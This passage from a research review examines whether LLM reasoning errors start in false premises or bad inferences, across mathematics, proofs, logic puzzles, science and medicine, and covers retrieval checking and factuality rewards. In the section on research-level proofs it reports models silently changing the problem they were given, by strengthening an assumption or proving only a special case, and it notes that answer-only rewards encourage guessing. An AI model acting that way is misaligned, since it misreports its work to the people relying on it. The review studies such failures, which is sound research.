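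Each error alone is enough to make the answer wrong, so the chain gives the right answer only when both are corrected. Correcting only the premise leaves the answer wrong, which makes the premise seem irrelevant, and correcting only the subtraction makes the inference seem irrelevant in the same way. At least 20 of the 34 wrong answers in Liévin and colleagues' study could be cases of this kind, so dividing them into "knowledge failures" and "reasoning failures" would be arbitrary.

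The studies above counted errors and did not run this experiment. Liévin and colleagues came closest when they added Wikipedia passages to the prompt. When InstructGPT wrote out its reasoning, its average accuracy on the licensing questions rose only from 46.1% to 46.4%. If false premises caused most of its mistakes, one might have expected a larger gain. But the passages came from a simple keyword search and may not have contained the missing facts, and the researchers did not track whether any particular premise changed.

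The experiment would be especially useful for answers like GPT-4's on potassium. If GPT-4 switched to the right option after the correction, the false claim was probably supporting its choice. If it kept its answer and found another objection to the right option, the claim was probably an excuse. However, "decreased total body potassium" was one of the options, so correcting the premise almost gives the answer away. A launch date makes a better test, since the model still has to work out the answer from it.

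## How often errors start in premises: mathematics and science

Because mathematics problems and logic puzzles state most of what a solver needs, most errors on them are bad inferences. Science questions depend more on memory, and models do considerably better on them when given the right facts. Research-level mathematics also depends on recalled premises, because a proof usually relies on published theorems.

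### Competition mathematics

Golladay and Bani Yaghoub (2025), in *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems*, gave three models 30 problems from a little-known Missouri contest, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They left out problems that ask for a proof. Experts sorted the errors into 11 types, and these were the most common:

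| Error type | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical error | 39% | 18% | 30% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 12% | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong or inefficient approach | 17% | 11% | 10% |
| Computational error | 5% | 11% | 30% |
| Fact error | 10% | 11% | 10% |

The three figures for fact errors are similar, but the samples are tiny. The percentages imply about 68 errors, of which 22 were logical and seven factual, and DeepSeek-V3's 10% is a single error. Still, logical errors outnumbered factual ones by about three to one, whereas in REVEAL's general-knowledge chains false factual steps outnumbered bad inferences by nearly four to one.

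Even seven may overstate the number of false recalled premises, because "fact error" covers both misstating a theorem and misusing one, and misuse is usually a bad inference. However, the 11 error types don't include misreading the question, which is the premise error one would most expect when the problem supplies the facts.

A broader study suggests that misreading is common. In *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2025) examined 300 failed answers from models with up to 30 billion parameters, half on mathematics and the rest on common sense and other reasoning tasks. They attributed 42% to faulty reasoning, 30% to misunderstanding the problem, 21.5% to computation and 6.5% to a bad plan. Some misunderstandings misstate a given premise, for example by attaching a number from the question to the wrong thing. The models were using the paper's method,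 which steers their attention back to the question as they write, so they might misread more often without it.

### Failed proofs and hidden assumptions

Proofs leave more room for unstated conditions. For *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, ten reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 attempted 200 proof problems, from middle-school to undergraduate level. The best model proved 59.5% of them and the worst 14%. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the proofs and labelled the errors. Four types dominated for every model:

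- **Logic violation:** a step breaks a rule of logic or algebra.
- **Hidden assumption:** the proof applies a theorem or operation without establishing the conditions it needs.
- **Vague argument:** the proof says "obviously" where it should give a reason.
- **Incomplete proof:** an essential part is missing.

The judge's verdicts on whole proofs agreed well with those of humans, but humans did not check the error types it assigned. The judge was also strict, and sometimes marked a proof incomplete for using a correct but unfamiliar theorem.

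The paper treats a hidden assumption as a form of hallucination, because the model uses a condition that the problem did not provide. Under the classification rule set out earlier, whether it is a premise error depends on what the model wrote:

| What the model does | Type of error |
|---|---|
| Differentiates a function that the problem says is continuous, without comment | Inference |
| Writes "the function is differentiable", then differentiates it | Premise (misreported) |
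| Swaps a limit and an infinite sum without comment | Inference |
| States without proof that a function is decreasing, when it is not | Premise |

The last two rows describe proofs printed in the paper. In the first, DeepSeek-R1 had to find the limit of a sum over the roots of an equation. It took the limit of each term and added the results, which is not always valid. It is valid here because the terms shrink roughly as fast as 1/k², but the proof doesn't argue this. The unstated premise is true but too substantial to leave to the reader.

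In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed an auxiliary function to be strictly decreasing and assumed that it was. The assumption is false, because the formula in the proof gives about −1.4 at x = 0.4 and about 0.2 at x = 0.6. This is a premise error because the model used the assumption without deriving it.

Many hidden assumptions are probably inference errors, since they do not appear in the model's written reasoning. But premise errors also appear under other labels. Gemini's proof that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third included, as a "fundamental axiom", the statement that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. The judge labelled this circular reasoning, but it is also a false recalled premise, because most formal systems of geometry prove that statement as a theorem.

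### Logic puzzles

Among these problems, logic puzzles state their premises most fully. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on 195 long puzzles in Chinese, with 922 sub-questions. A typical sub-question asks which arrangements the rules allow, or how many there are. Another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, assigned each wrong answer to one of nine categories, and the table gives the three largest.

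| Model | Sub-questions wrong | Missed valid cases | Included invalid cases | Misread a rule or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.4% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.1% | 41.7% | 11.8% | 26.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.1% | 44.6% | 16.2% | 11.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.4% | 49.7% | 13.8% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.8% | 44.4% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 26.8% | 44.0% | 16.8% | 14.0% |
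| GLM-5.3 | 32.8% | 41.4% | 16.7% | 15.3% |

The last three columns are shares of each model's classified errors. Missed and invalid cases together make up 50% to 64% of these errors, and misreading makes up 12% to 26%. A model that misses a case has drawn a conclusion ("these are all the possibilities") that does not follow from the rules. A model that includes an invalid case has often failed to apply a rule. This is also an inference error, even if the model forgot the rule, unless it wrote down a false version of it.

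Misreadings make up the largest share of errors in the two most accurate models, but not because those models misread more often. Multiplying the columns gives a misreading in about 1.5% of sub-questions for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 3.8% for Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro. The strongest models have mainly become better at keeping track of the possibilities, so misreadings make up more of their remaining errors.

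Golladay and Bani Yaghoub noticed a similar weakness in much older models, which would check one or two cases of a competition problem and assume the rest behaved the same way.

### Science questions

Science questions need both recall and inference. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, separated the two by supplying the facts:

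1. A strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, answers a science question and writes out its chain of thought.
2. DeepSeek-R1 then extracts the general facts from that chain, leaving out anything specific to the question.
3. A smaller model receives the question with those facts in front of it.

They tested two small models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. They also tested versions of both that they had trained on worked reasoning in mathematics and science.

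| Model | Accuracy without added facts | Accuracy with DeepSeek-R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on reasoning | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on reasoning | 39.4% | 54.7% |

The facts alone raised accuracy by 12 points for Qwen and 15 for Llama, more than the reasoning training did. Combining the two gave roughly the sum of their gains, which suggests that they fix different problems. Accuracy barely changed when the original models received facts extracted from their own chains, so the benefit came from the content of the facts, not the format. In Liévin and colleagues' medical experiment, by contrast, passages from a simple keyword search hardly helped.

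The supplied facts removed only about a fifth of the original models' wrong answers. They may also do more than fill gaps in memory. Li and colleagues point out that a list of the key facts narrows the search for a solution, even if the model already knew them all.

Another test suggests that models often fail to bring up facts they have learned. Li and colleagues took the facts that a mathematics-trained version of Qwen had used on GPQA and tested both that version and the original on them. The original answered 72.3% correctly and the trained version 73.0%. But on MMLU-Pro, another set of questions, the original scored 63.7% when given the trained version's facts and 59.0% when given its own. Training on mathematics had apparently made the model better at recalling relevant science.

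As with the knowledge errors in Liévin and colleagues' study, these results are about missing premises at least as much as false ones.

The balance also depends heavily on which questions researchers choose. Li and colleagues built a harder set from questions a model got wrong with little time to think but right with more. In a sample from that set, people attributed 90% of the wrong answers to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The selection nearly guarantees this result, since extra thinking had already fixed those answers.

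### Research-level mathematics

In a research proof, a model has to recall or look up each theorem it uses and state it correctly. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own unpublished work and later added solutions and comments. In one question, the mathematician Martin Hairer asks whether two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent, meaning that they give probability zero to the same events, and the answer is no.

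Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, describe a model that got this wrong by stating that one of the measures is equivalent to a simpler one, the Gaussian free field. The model called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", but it is false in three dimensions, the case in the question. The model then reasoned validly from this premise to a wrong answer, as in the Texas argument, but here few readers could spot the false premise. On another question, several attempts cited lemmas that do not exist, and at least one seems to have cited an invented paper.

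Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also audited eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, wrote for three of the questions. All eight were wrong. A program matched 16 of the proofs' 22 citations to real papers and could not determine whether the other six were real. But the program only looked for a paper with a matching author's surname or a similar title. It did not check whether the paper contained the cited theorem, so the audit does not measure how often the model misquoted its sources.

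Each of the eight proofs also relied on an important claim that it neither proved nor cited. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this "premise smuggling", but under the classification rule some of these cases would be premise errors and others inference errors. In two or three attempts at Hairer's question, the model stated a claim that fails in three dimensions, which is a premise error. Most of the other proofs used a real theorem or a standard argument in a setting where it does not apply, which is an inference error.

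Stronger models have similar problems. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that "a high percentage" of the citations in research-level proofs by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 were faulty when nothing checked them, but gives no figure. Some theorems were invented, some had the wrong source, and some cited papers did not contain the claimed statement. It also reports that models changed the problem without saying so, for example by strengthening an assumption or proving only a special case. Every step of the resulting proof may be valid, but it starts from a misreported given premise and proves a different theorem.

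An and colleagues therefore built a system that compares the problem statement word by word with the original, and each cited theorem with its source, before checking the proof's steps. GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs. The system accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and expert mathematicians accepted all 17. This is encouraging, but 17 successes are compatible with a true error rate as high as 16% among accepted proofs.

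The second round of First Proof came closer to a systematic count. Its organisers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems from academic teams on ten new problems (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that at least seven of the problems received a passing solution. However, several solutions credited their sources so poorly that referees would have called it plagiarism if a person had written them. Poor attribution is a different fault from misquoting, since a theorem without a citation can still be true.

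*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collects 24 errors from 16 of these proofs, using only solutions on which the referees agreed, but does not separate false premises from bad inferences. These reports show that strong models rely on false or invented theorems, but none gives a reliable rate.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant can rule out most of these errors. The best known, Lean, is a formal language with a program that checks proofs written in it. Lean accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and theorems it has already checked. If a model cites an invented lemma, Lean reports an error. If a model applies a real theorem without establishing its conditions, Lean rejects the step until each condition is proved. A proof can add its own axioms, but Lean will list them on request.

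Lean cannot tell whether the formal statement says what its author meant. The museum example takes two lines:

```
theorem gallery (launch opened : ℕ) (h1 : launch = 1992)
    (h2 : opened = launch + 15) : opened = 2007 := by omega
```

The first line introduces two whole numbers and assumes that one of them, `launch`, is 1992. The second line assumes that the other, `opened`, is 15 more, and concludes that it is 2007. `omega` is a built-in procedure that finds the proof. Lean correctly accepts the proof, which shows only that the gallery opened in 2007 *if* the launch was in 1992. Nothing in Lean connects the name `launch` to a telescope.

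In pure mathematics, the statement to be proved can be wrong even though no measurements are involved. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Someone who writes "a − b + b = a" with ordinary subtraction in mind has therefore written a false statement, since 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. Contradictory assumptions cause the opposite problem, because every conclusion follows from them, as it does in a solver such as Z3. A person has to check that the statement and its definitions express the intended theorem.

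### How often formal statements are wrong

Even experts often get the translation wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 theorems from a leading journal that people translated into Lean and reviewed. AI models then audited the translations in three rounds and found mistakes in 11, which the researchers confirmed and fixed before release. By October 2026, the AI system Axiom Prover had proved 40 of the 50 statements in Lean. If the mistakes had remained, some of those proofs might have correctly proved the wrong theorem.

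Other collections have similar problems:

| Collection | Evidence of unfaithful translation |
|---|---|
| Annals theorems, after human review | Mistakes in 11 of 50 (22%) |
| FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 statements | 511 corrections |
| FOLIO, a set of logic questions | 42.5% of formal versions incorrect |
| HyperLogic, where two AI translations gave the same answer | Both needed correction in 27.0% of cases |

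These rates are not directly comparable. For example, one statement in FormalConjectures may have needed several corrections, and the HyperLogic puzzles are much longer than a FOLIO question. The rate was much lower for the short puzzle steps that Ansari and Liza inspected. The mistakes still matter, because correcting the labels in FOLIO changed models' measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points, according to an audit cited by Zhang, Peng and colleagues.

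*HyperLogic* shows the risk of using one translation to check another. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 translated each puzzle independently, and a solver worked out the answer from each translation. When the answers matched, both translations were faithful only 58.7% of the time. In another 14.3% of these cases, the puzzle was ambiguous.

The Annals audit also found that seven of the 50 theorems were false as published in the journal, because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. A model could quote such a theorem word for word, with a correct citation, and still start from a false premise. Checking the quotation against the source would not reveal the error, but Lean would not accept a proof of the theorem until someone added the missing assumption.

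## Checking premises against retrieved evidence

Even with Lean, someone has to look up factual premises, such as the Hubble telescope's launch date. Retrieval checking automates the lookup. A program extracts the factual claims from a chain, searches a collection of documents for each one, and has a language model compare the claim with the passages it finds. This is the most direct remedy for premises that a model has recalled incorrectly. It can raise accuracy a great deal when the collection contains the fact the model got wrong, but it can lower accuracy when the collection is a poor match for the questions.

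### One premise, five stages

Systems differ in the details, but most of them do the following:

1. Pick out the steps that assert facts.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Search for passages about it.
4. Compare the claim with the passages.
5. Accept the claim, correct it, or mark it as unsupported.

A chain of reasoning in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong at each stage. A model is asked what pattern of blood flow a duplex Doppler ultrasound shows in the veins of the leg. The correct option is "monophasic", but the model writes that the most common pattern in these veins is triphasic and chooses that option. Triphasic flow is typical of arteries.

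The false claim comes in the fifth step. The first step states only that the model needs to consider the question, so a checker should skip it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model decide whether each sentence contains a claim that evidence could settle, using the two sentences on either side as context. This works only for claims that are in the text. If the chain had skipped to "So the answer is triphasic", it would have contained no general statement about veins for the checker to pick out.

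The sixth step begins "This triphasic pattern is due to", which is useless as a search query until the checker replaces "this". But rewriting can change what a claim means. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) therefore keeps negations, quantities, times and words such as "may". If the rewrite here left out "veins", the claim would become "Triphasic flow is the most common pattern in the leg", and a passage about arteries would seem to confirm it.

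A false claim can steer the search away from the source that would refute it. For example, the word "triphasic" will tend to bring up passages about arteries, even when the query also includes "veins". *CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by searching with the original question as well as the claim.

Suppose the search does find a passage about veins. Many textbooks call normal flow in the leg veins "phasic" because it rises and falls with breathing, and a careless judge could take this as support for "triphasic". A judge can also read the evidence correctly and return the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judging model wrote in its explanation that the evidence refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its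 verdict. A safety rule then found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

Finally, correcting "triphasic" to "monophasic" in the fifth step does not fix the later steps. The sixth step still attributes the triphasic pattern to the opening and closing of valves, and the seventh still contains the wrong option, so the model has to rewrite both.

### Checking while the model is reasoning

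Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by pausing a reasoning model after each paragraph. A second model lists the factual claims that matter to the question, and a program searches for documents about each one. The second model then edits only the words that the documents show to be wrong, and leaves the paragraph unchanged if the facts are right or the documents are irrelevant. The reasoning model continues from the edited text, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds.

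They tested this on five sets of questions. Four require combining facts, and the fifth, SimpleQA, has short factual questions. The scores below are averages of exact match and F1 (word overlap with the reference answer) over all five sets.

| Method | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 21.8 | 20.6 | 17.7 |
| One search before reasoning | 31.6 | 30.3 | 26.8 |
| Search-o1 (the model searches as it reasons) | 41.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
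| CheckRLM | 45.4 | 43.8 | 41.8 |

This is the best current evidence that search reduces false premises in reasoning models, but it is indirect, because Xu and colleagues scored the answers rather than counting false premises. Their searches both correct facts the model got wrong and supply facts it lacked. Search-o1 also supplies missing facts, so the 3.9-point difference between it and CheckRLM is a better guide to what the corrections add.

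The editing model, Llama 3.3 70B, was larger than any of the reasoning models in the table and may have contributed facts from its own memory. But this can't explain most of the gain, because a much smaller editor also helped. QwQ-32B's F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 46.4 after a single search, 65.5 with an untrained 14-billion-parameter editor, and 73.4 with Llama.

Checking the chain only after the model had finished was less effective. In one of the paper's examples, the model names the wrong director for a film and then gives that man's date of birth. A late check corrects the name but not the date. Even the full method often failed on obscure facts. On SimpleQA, it raised QwQ-32B's exact matches from 4.6% to only 30.4%.

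### Choosing which steps to check

Searching at every step takes time and can bring in distracting passages. PULSE, the method that Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to find the doubtful steps from the model's internal activity. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents a step as a long list of numbers, or vector. PULSE measures how much this vector turns and moves between one layer and the next:

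turn = angle(hₗ, hₗ₊₁) / angle(h_first, h_last)

move = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖h_last − h_first‖

Here hₗ is the vector at layer l, averaged over the words of the step, and "first" and "last" mark the range of layers that PULSE uses. The vectors changed more erratically in steps with factual errors. A small classifier converts the measurements into a probability of error. If the probability is high enough, the program searches for a passage and has the model rewrite the step.

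#### What counts as a faulty step

To train the classifier, Zhao and colleagues labelled a step as a factual error if it contained at least one claim that was false or unsupported by established knowledge. Under this rule, a valid inference from an earlier false premise is not a factual error unless the step also states something false. In the vein chain, the fifth, sixth and seventh steps count as errors, because the sixth invents a mechanism and the seventh repeats the false claim that the flow is triphasic. "If the flow is triphasic, the third option is correct" would not count. The rule is less clear about an error carried over from an earlier step and stated as fact, such as "So the gallery opened in 2007."

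Factual errors appeared in 26.0% of the training steps, 36.4% of the test steps on medical entrance questions (MedMCQA) and 22.1% of the test steps on biology questions. The 36.4% figure is not typical, because it comes from questions that the model often got wrong. All three figures overstate the number of separate false premises, since a repeated claim counts each time it appears.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier caught 86% of the faulty steps in the MedMCQA test, but only half of the steps it flagged were faulty. In biology, it caught 68% of the faulty steps, and only 36% of the steps it flagged were faulty.

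#### Gains from selective search

Zhao and colleagues compared PULSE with no search and with a search at every step. These are averages over four sets of medical and biology questions, using the version of PULSE that puts the retrieved passage before the question:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Searches per question | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 59.3% | 0 | 57.4% | 0 |
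| Search at every step | 69.3% | 5.1 | 70.0% | 7.7 |
| PULSE | 70.0% | 2.7 | 68.9% | 2.2 |

PULSE was about as accurate as searching at every step, but used 46% fewer searches with Qwen and 72% fewer with Llama. The study did not test whether PULSE is better than a single search at the start. CheckRLM did beat a single search, but in tests with different models and questions.

On difficult clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, Qwen's accuracy was 50.3% without search, 55.3% with searches at random steps and 58.8% with PULSE, which used a similar number of searches. More than half of PULSE's gain therefore came from retrieving passages at all, rather than from choosing when to search.

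The passages were unusually helpful because GPT-5.1 had written them in advance from each question, its correct answer and a model's chain of reasoning, listing the facts each step needed. Zhao and colleagues removed statements that gave away the answer, but the collection was still tailored to the mistakes models make on these questions.

Results were much weaker with public sources. On 500 of the *JAMA* questions, with a collection of medical textbooks, accuracy fell from 51.4% without search to 47.6% with PULSE and 45.4% with a search at every step. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to missing facts and irrelevant passages. They then tried 600 questions from MedQA, another medical exam collection, with the clinical reference StatPearls and a more careful search procedure. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 63.5%, a gain of 11 correct answers that could be due to chance. PULSE is promising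 for reducing the number of searches, but it has not yet been proven to correct medical premises from public sources.

### What still goes wrong with retrieval

Two medical studies categorized the wrong answers of systems with access to documents and got almost opposite results. *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 errors by a 4-billion-parameter model. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) examined all 18 errors its system made on CondMedQA, a set of 100 questions in which a detail about the patient changes the right answer.

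| Cause of the wrong answer | Emergency medicine | CondMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failed | 20.3% | 11 of 18 |
| Fact lost when the system processed the document | Not a category | 5 of 18 |
| Relevant passage found but not used | 20.3% | Not a category |
| Question misread | 15.3% | Not a category |
| Faulty reasoning | 42.4% | 2 of 18 |
| Model rejected every option | 1.7% | Not a category |

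The emergency-medicine percentages fit 59 labels better than 50, so some answers probably had more than one.

Much of the contrast arises because the two teams mean different things by "retrieval". Ge and colleagues searched about 40,000 sections of teaching material and millions of patient records, and retrieval failed if nothing relevant turned up. Parekh and colleagues gave their system the right documents from the start. The system converted these into a network of facts, ranked paths through the network, and passed only the top three to the answering model. A retrieval error here meant that the right fact was in the network but ranked too low.

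One such question is which antibiotic to use for scrub typhus during pregnancy. The network correctly linked the disease to azithromycin for pregnant patients, but the stronger link to doxycycline, the usual drug, dominated the ranking, so the system answered doxycycline. Ge and colleagues would probably not have called this a retrieval failure, since the system had the relevant document.

The models also differed, since GPT-5.2, which wrote the CondMedQA answers, is a much stronger reasoner than a 4-billion-parameter model. One of the two reasoning errors counted against it may not be an error. The question was which tuberculosis drug "should be replaced" for a patient on certain HIV medicines. GPT-5.2 named rifampin, the drug to be replaced, which seems to be the right answer to the question as worded, but the answer key gives rifabutin, the replacement.

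A model that misreads a question can adopt a false premise that checking medical sources will not reveal. Ge and colleagues describe a model that was asked for the age cutoff for using a defibrillator on a patient. It thought the question was about the operator's age and chose 18 years, when the answer was one year. A search for rules about operators might have confirmed its premise.

True passages can also mislead a model. In one case from Zhao and colleagues' paper, an eight-year-old girl has abnormal membranes on both retinas, and the next step should be a family history and genetic testing. Another method for timing the searches retrieved relevant statements about surgery for her probable condition, and the model recommended surgery before anyone had confirmed the diagnosis. PULSE searched at a different step and found a passage that pointed to the diagnosis, which led the model to the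 right answer.

Pavlíček and colleagues separated the search from the judgement more cleanly, using 293 standalone claims and a 9-billion-parameter model. When they searched small collections built from the annotators' evidence, a single search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Because this left almost nothing to find, more elaborate search methods brought no consistent gain, though they used two to nine times as many model calls.

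When they then searched the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Extra searching did not recover the loss. Among the Wikipedia claims, the loss was concentrated in those that annotators had found too little evidence to decide. The system may have mistaken irrelevant text for evidence, or found evidence that the annotators missed.

*Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) reports that failed searches and incorrect reasoning both became more frequent as questions required more steps.

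### When the evidence contradicts the model's memory

A correct passage helps only if the model uses it. Feng, Chen and colleagues (January 2026) tested this in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* with a benchmark called TRACK. For each question, they listed the facts needed to answer it and asked the model about each fact ten times. If the correct answer was not the most common reply, they counted the fact as unknown. They then asked the full question with and without supplying the unknown facts. One question asks where the UK prime minister's spouse was born, and a model with old training data might still name Rishi Sunak as prime minister.

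| Right answers without → with the facts | Facts from Wikidata | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6% → 34.0% | 29.3% → 27.1% | 40.4% → 40.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.8% → 91.6% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 85.0% → 87.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8% → 93.7% | 48.0% → 49.2% | 94.0% → 98.7% |

The paper stresses that correct facts often improve accuracy only a little and can even lower it. The decreases in this table are within the margin of error, but Llama's failure to improve is striking because it was given the facts it needed. Qwen and GPT-4.1-mini used the Wikidata facts very well, so models can overcome the conflict with memory, at least when the facts are simple and the models are stronger.

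In programming, the facts described how to use particular software functions. The reasoning model o4-mini followed all the required facts in 77.0% of its solutions, but only 40.6% both followed them and worked. When solutions followed the facts but still failed, the cause was mostly bad inferences, and better retrieval would not fix those failures.

Irrelevant facts made the smaller models less accurate. Feng and colleagues added the unknown facts from up to 500 questions at once. Qwen3 8B had answered 77.7% of Wikidata questions correctly with reasoning that included every required fact, and this share fell to 51.5%. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. A search that returns many loosely related passages may therefore undo some of the benefit of finding the right one.

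The opposite risk is that a model will give up a true belief because of a false passage. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that models that do well on TRACK could be more vulnerable to misinformation and malicious instructions. TRACK supplies only correct facts, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell a good source from a bad one.

### "Unsupported" and "false"

*Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) describes how automated fact-checkers commonly label a claim as supported, refuted or inconclusive. An inconclusive result may mean that no source covers the claim, that the search missed the source, or that the judge failed to use it. In the small-collection test, Pavlíček and colleagues found 34 claims that the system had labelled "not enough information" but annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained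 in 15 of these cases, and a safety rule overturned its verdict in the other 18.

In REVEAL, about half of the unsupported steps checked by hand were true, so treating every unsupported claim as false would discard many true ones. Such mistakes matter less for ReasonDiag, the inspection tool from Chen and colleagues, because a person reviews its flags. An automatic editor that deleted every unsupported claim could ruin a good chain. CheckRLM leaves the text unchanged when the documents it retrieves are irrelevant, so a false premise remains in those cases.

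Sources are often missing. Pavlíček and colleagues used 99 real-world claims for which annotators had cited web pages. The archived collections contained all the cited pages for 39 claims and none for 33.

Other sources go out of date. TRACK lists "The current UK Prime Minister is Keir Starmer" as a fact. That was true in September 2025, the date set for its questions, but it is no longer true. A checker that drops the date when it rewrites a claim could mark a true statement as false or confirm an outdated one.

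Sources can also seem to conflict when both are right. One medical page may recommend doxycycline for scrub typhus while another recommends azithromycin, because the second is about pregnant patients. If the checker drops that condition, it creates a false contradiction. Resolving a real conflict requires judging which source is more reliable. Counting pages is a poor substitute, since websites copy one another. Pavlíček and colleagues' checker can return "conflicting evidence" as a verdict. CheckRLM uses a single collection and has no method for resolving conflicts between collections.

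### The cost of checking

For each paragraph of reasoning, CheckRLM makes two extra model calls and runs one search for the question plus one for each claim. A chain of ten paragraphs with three claims each would therefore take 20 extra calls and 40 searches. But Xu and colleagues report that on 2WikiMultiHopQA their method used less time and fewer tokens than searching once before reasoning. They suggest that correcting errors early prevents long detours in the model's reasoning.

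For standalone claims, Pavlíček and colleagues' simplest method used about one model call per claim, and the more elaborate ones used two to ten. PULSE reduces the number of searches, but it needs access to the model's internal vectors, which companies that sell access to closed models do not usually provide. Developers can also do some of the searching during training by making agreement with retrieved evidence part of the reward.

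## Rewarding true premises during training

A retrieval check has to run every time a model answers a question. If developers run it during training instead, the model may learn to start from true premises on its own. Several teams report large gains from this. But in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained one model with five published methods and found almost no improvement over the same model without that training.

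### What happens when only the final answer counts

Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding right final answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several chains for the same question. Each chain i earns a reward Rᵢ, and the training program compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage of chain i = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

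A positive advantage makes every word of the chain more likely in future, and a negative one makes every word less likely. Suppose a model writes four chains for the question of whether the Hubble gallery was open by the end of 2010:

| Chain | Launch date | Opening year | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1990 | 2005 | Yes (right) | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 1992 | 2007 | Yes (right) | 1 | +0.58 |
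| 4 | 1990 | 2015 (adds 25) | No (wrong) | 0 | −1.73 |

Training makes the false date in chain 3 more likely and the true date in chain 4 less likely. These accidental effects even out over many samples, but nothing in this question pushes the model towards 1990.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same reward encourages guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

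Some reasoning models make more factual mistakes than their non-reasoning counterparts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, checked long answers to six sets of questions against web searches. The search results supported 55.0% of the claims by DeepSeek-V3 and 44.7% of those by its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found a similar gap on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. V3 answered 53.0% of them truthfully and R1 answered 45.2%.

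Li and Ng also read 200 cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to an incorrect reasoning step, a category that covers both false premises and bad inferences. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the reward, since R1 and V3 may differ in other parts of their training. The effect is not universal, since in *Knowledge or Reasoning?* reinforcement learning made medical chains agree with textbooks more often.

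### Scoring each sentence against evidence

Li and Ng's remedy is called Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). It splits the reasoning into sentences and uses a separate model to compare each one with Wikipedia passages that come with the training question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages entail it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. For a chain of N sentences, the reward is

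reward = answer score + (1/N) × Σ sentence scores

where the answer score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program calculates each chain's advantage A from these rewards and then adjusts it sentence by sentence:

- If the evidence supports the sentence, its words get +|A|.
- If the evidence contradicts the sentence, its words get −|A|.
- If the evidence does neither, its words get A.

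Suppose the passages state that Hubble went into space in 1990 and that the gallery opened in 2005. Counting only the two sentences that give those years, the four chains now come out as follows:

| Chain | Reward | A | Launch date | Opening year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | +1 | 1990: +1 | 2005: +1 |
| 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 | 1992: −1 | 2007: −1 |
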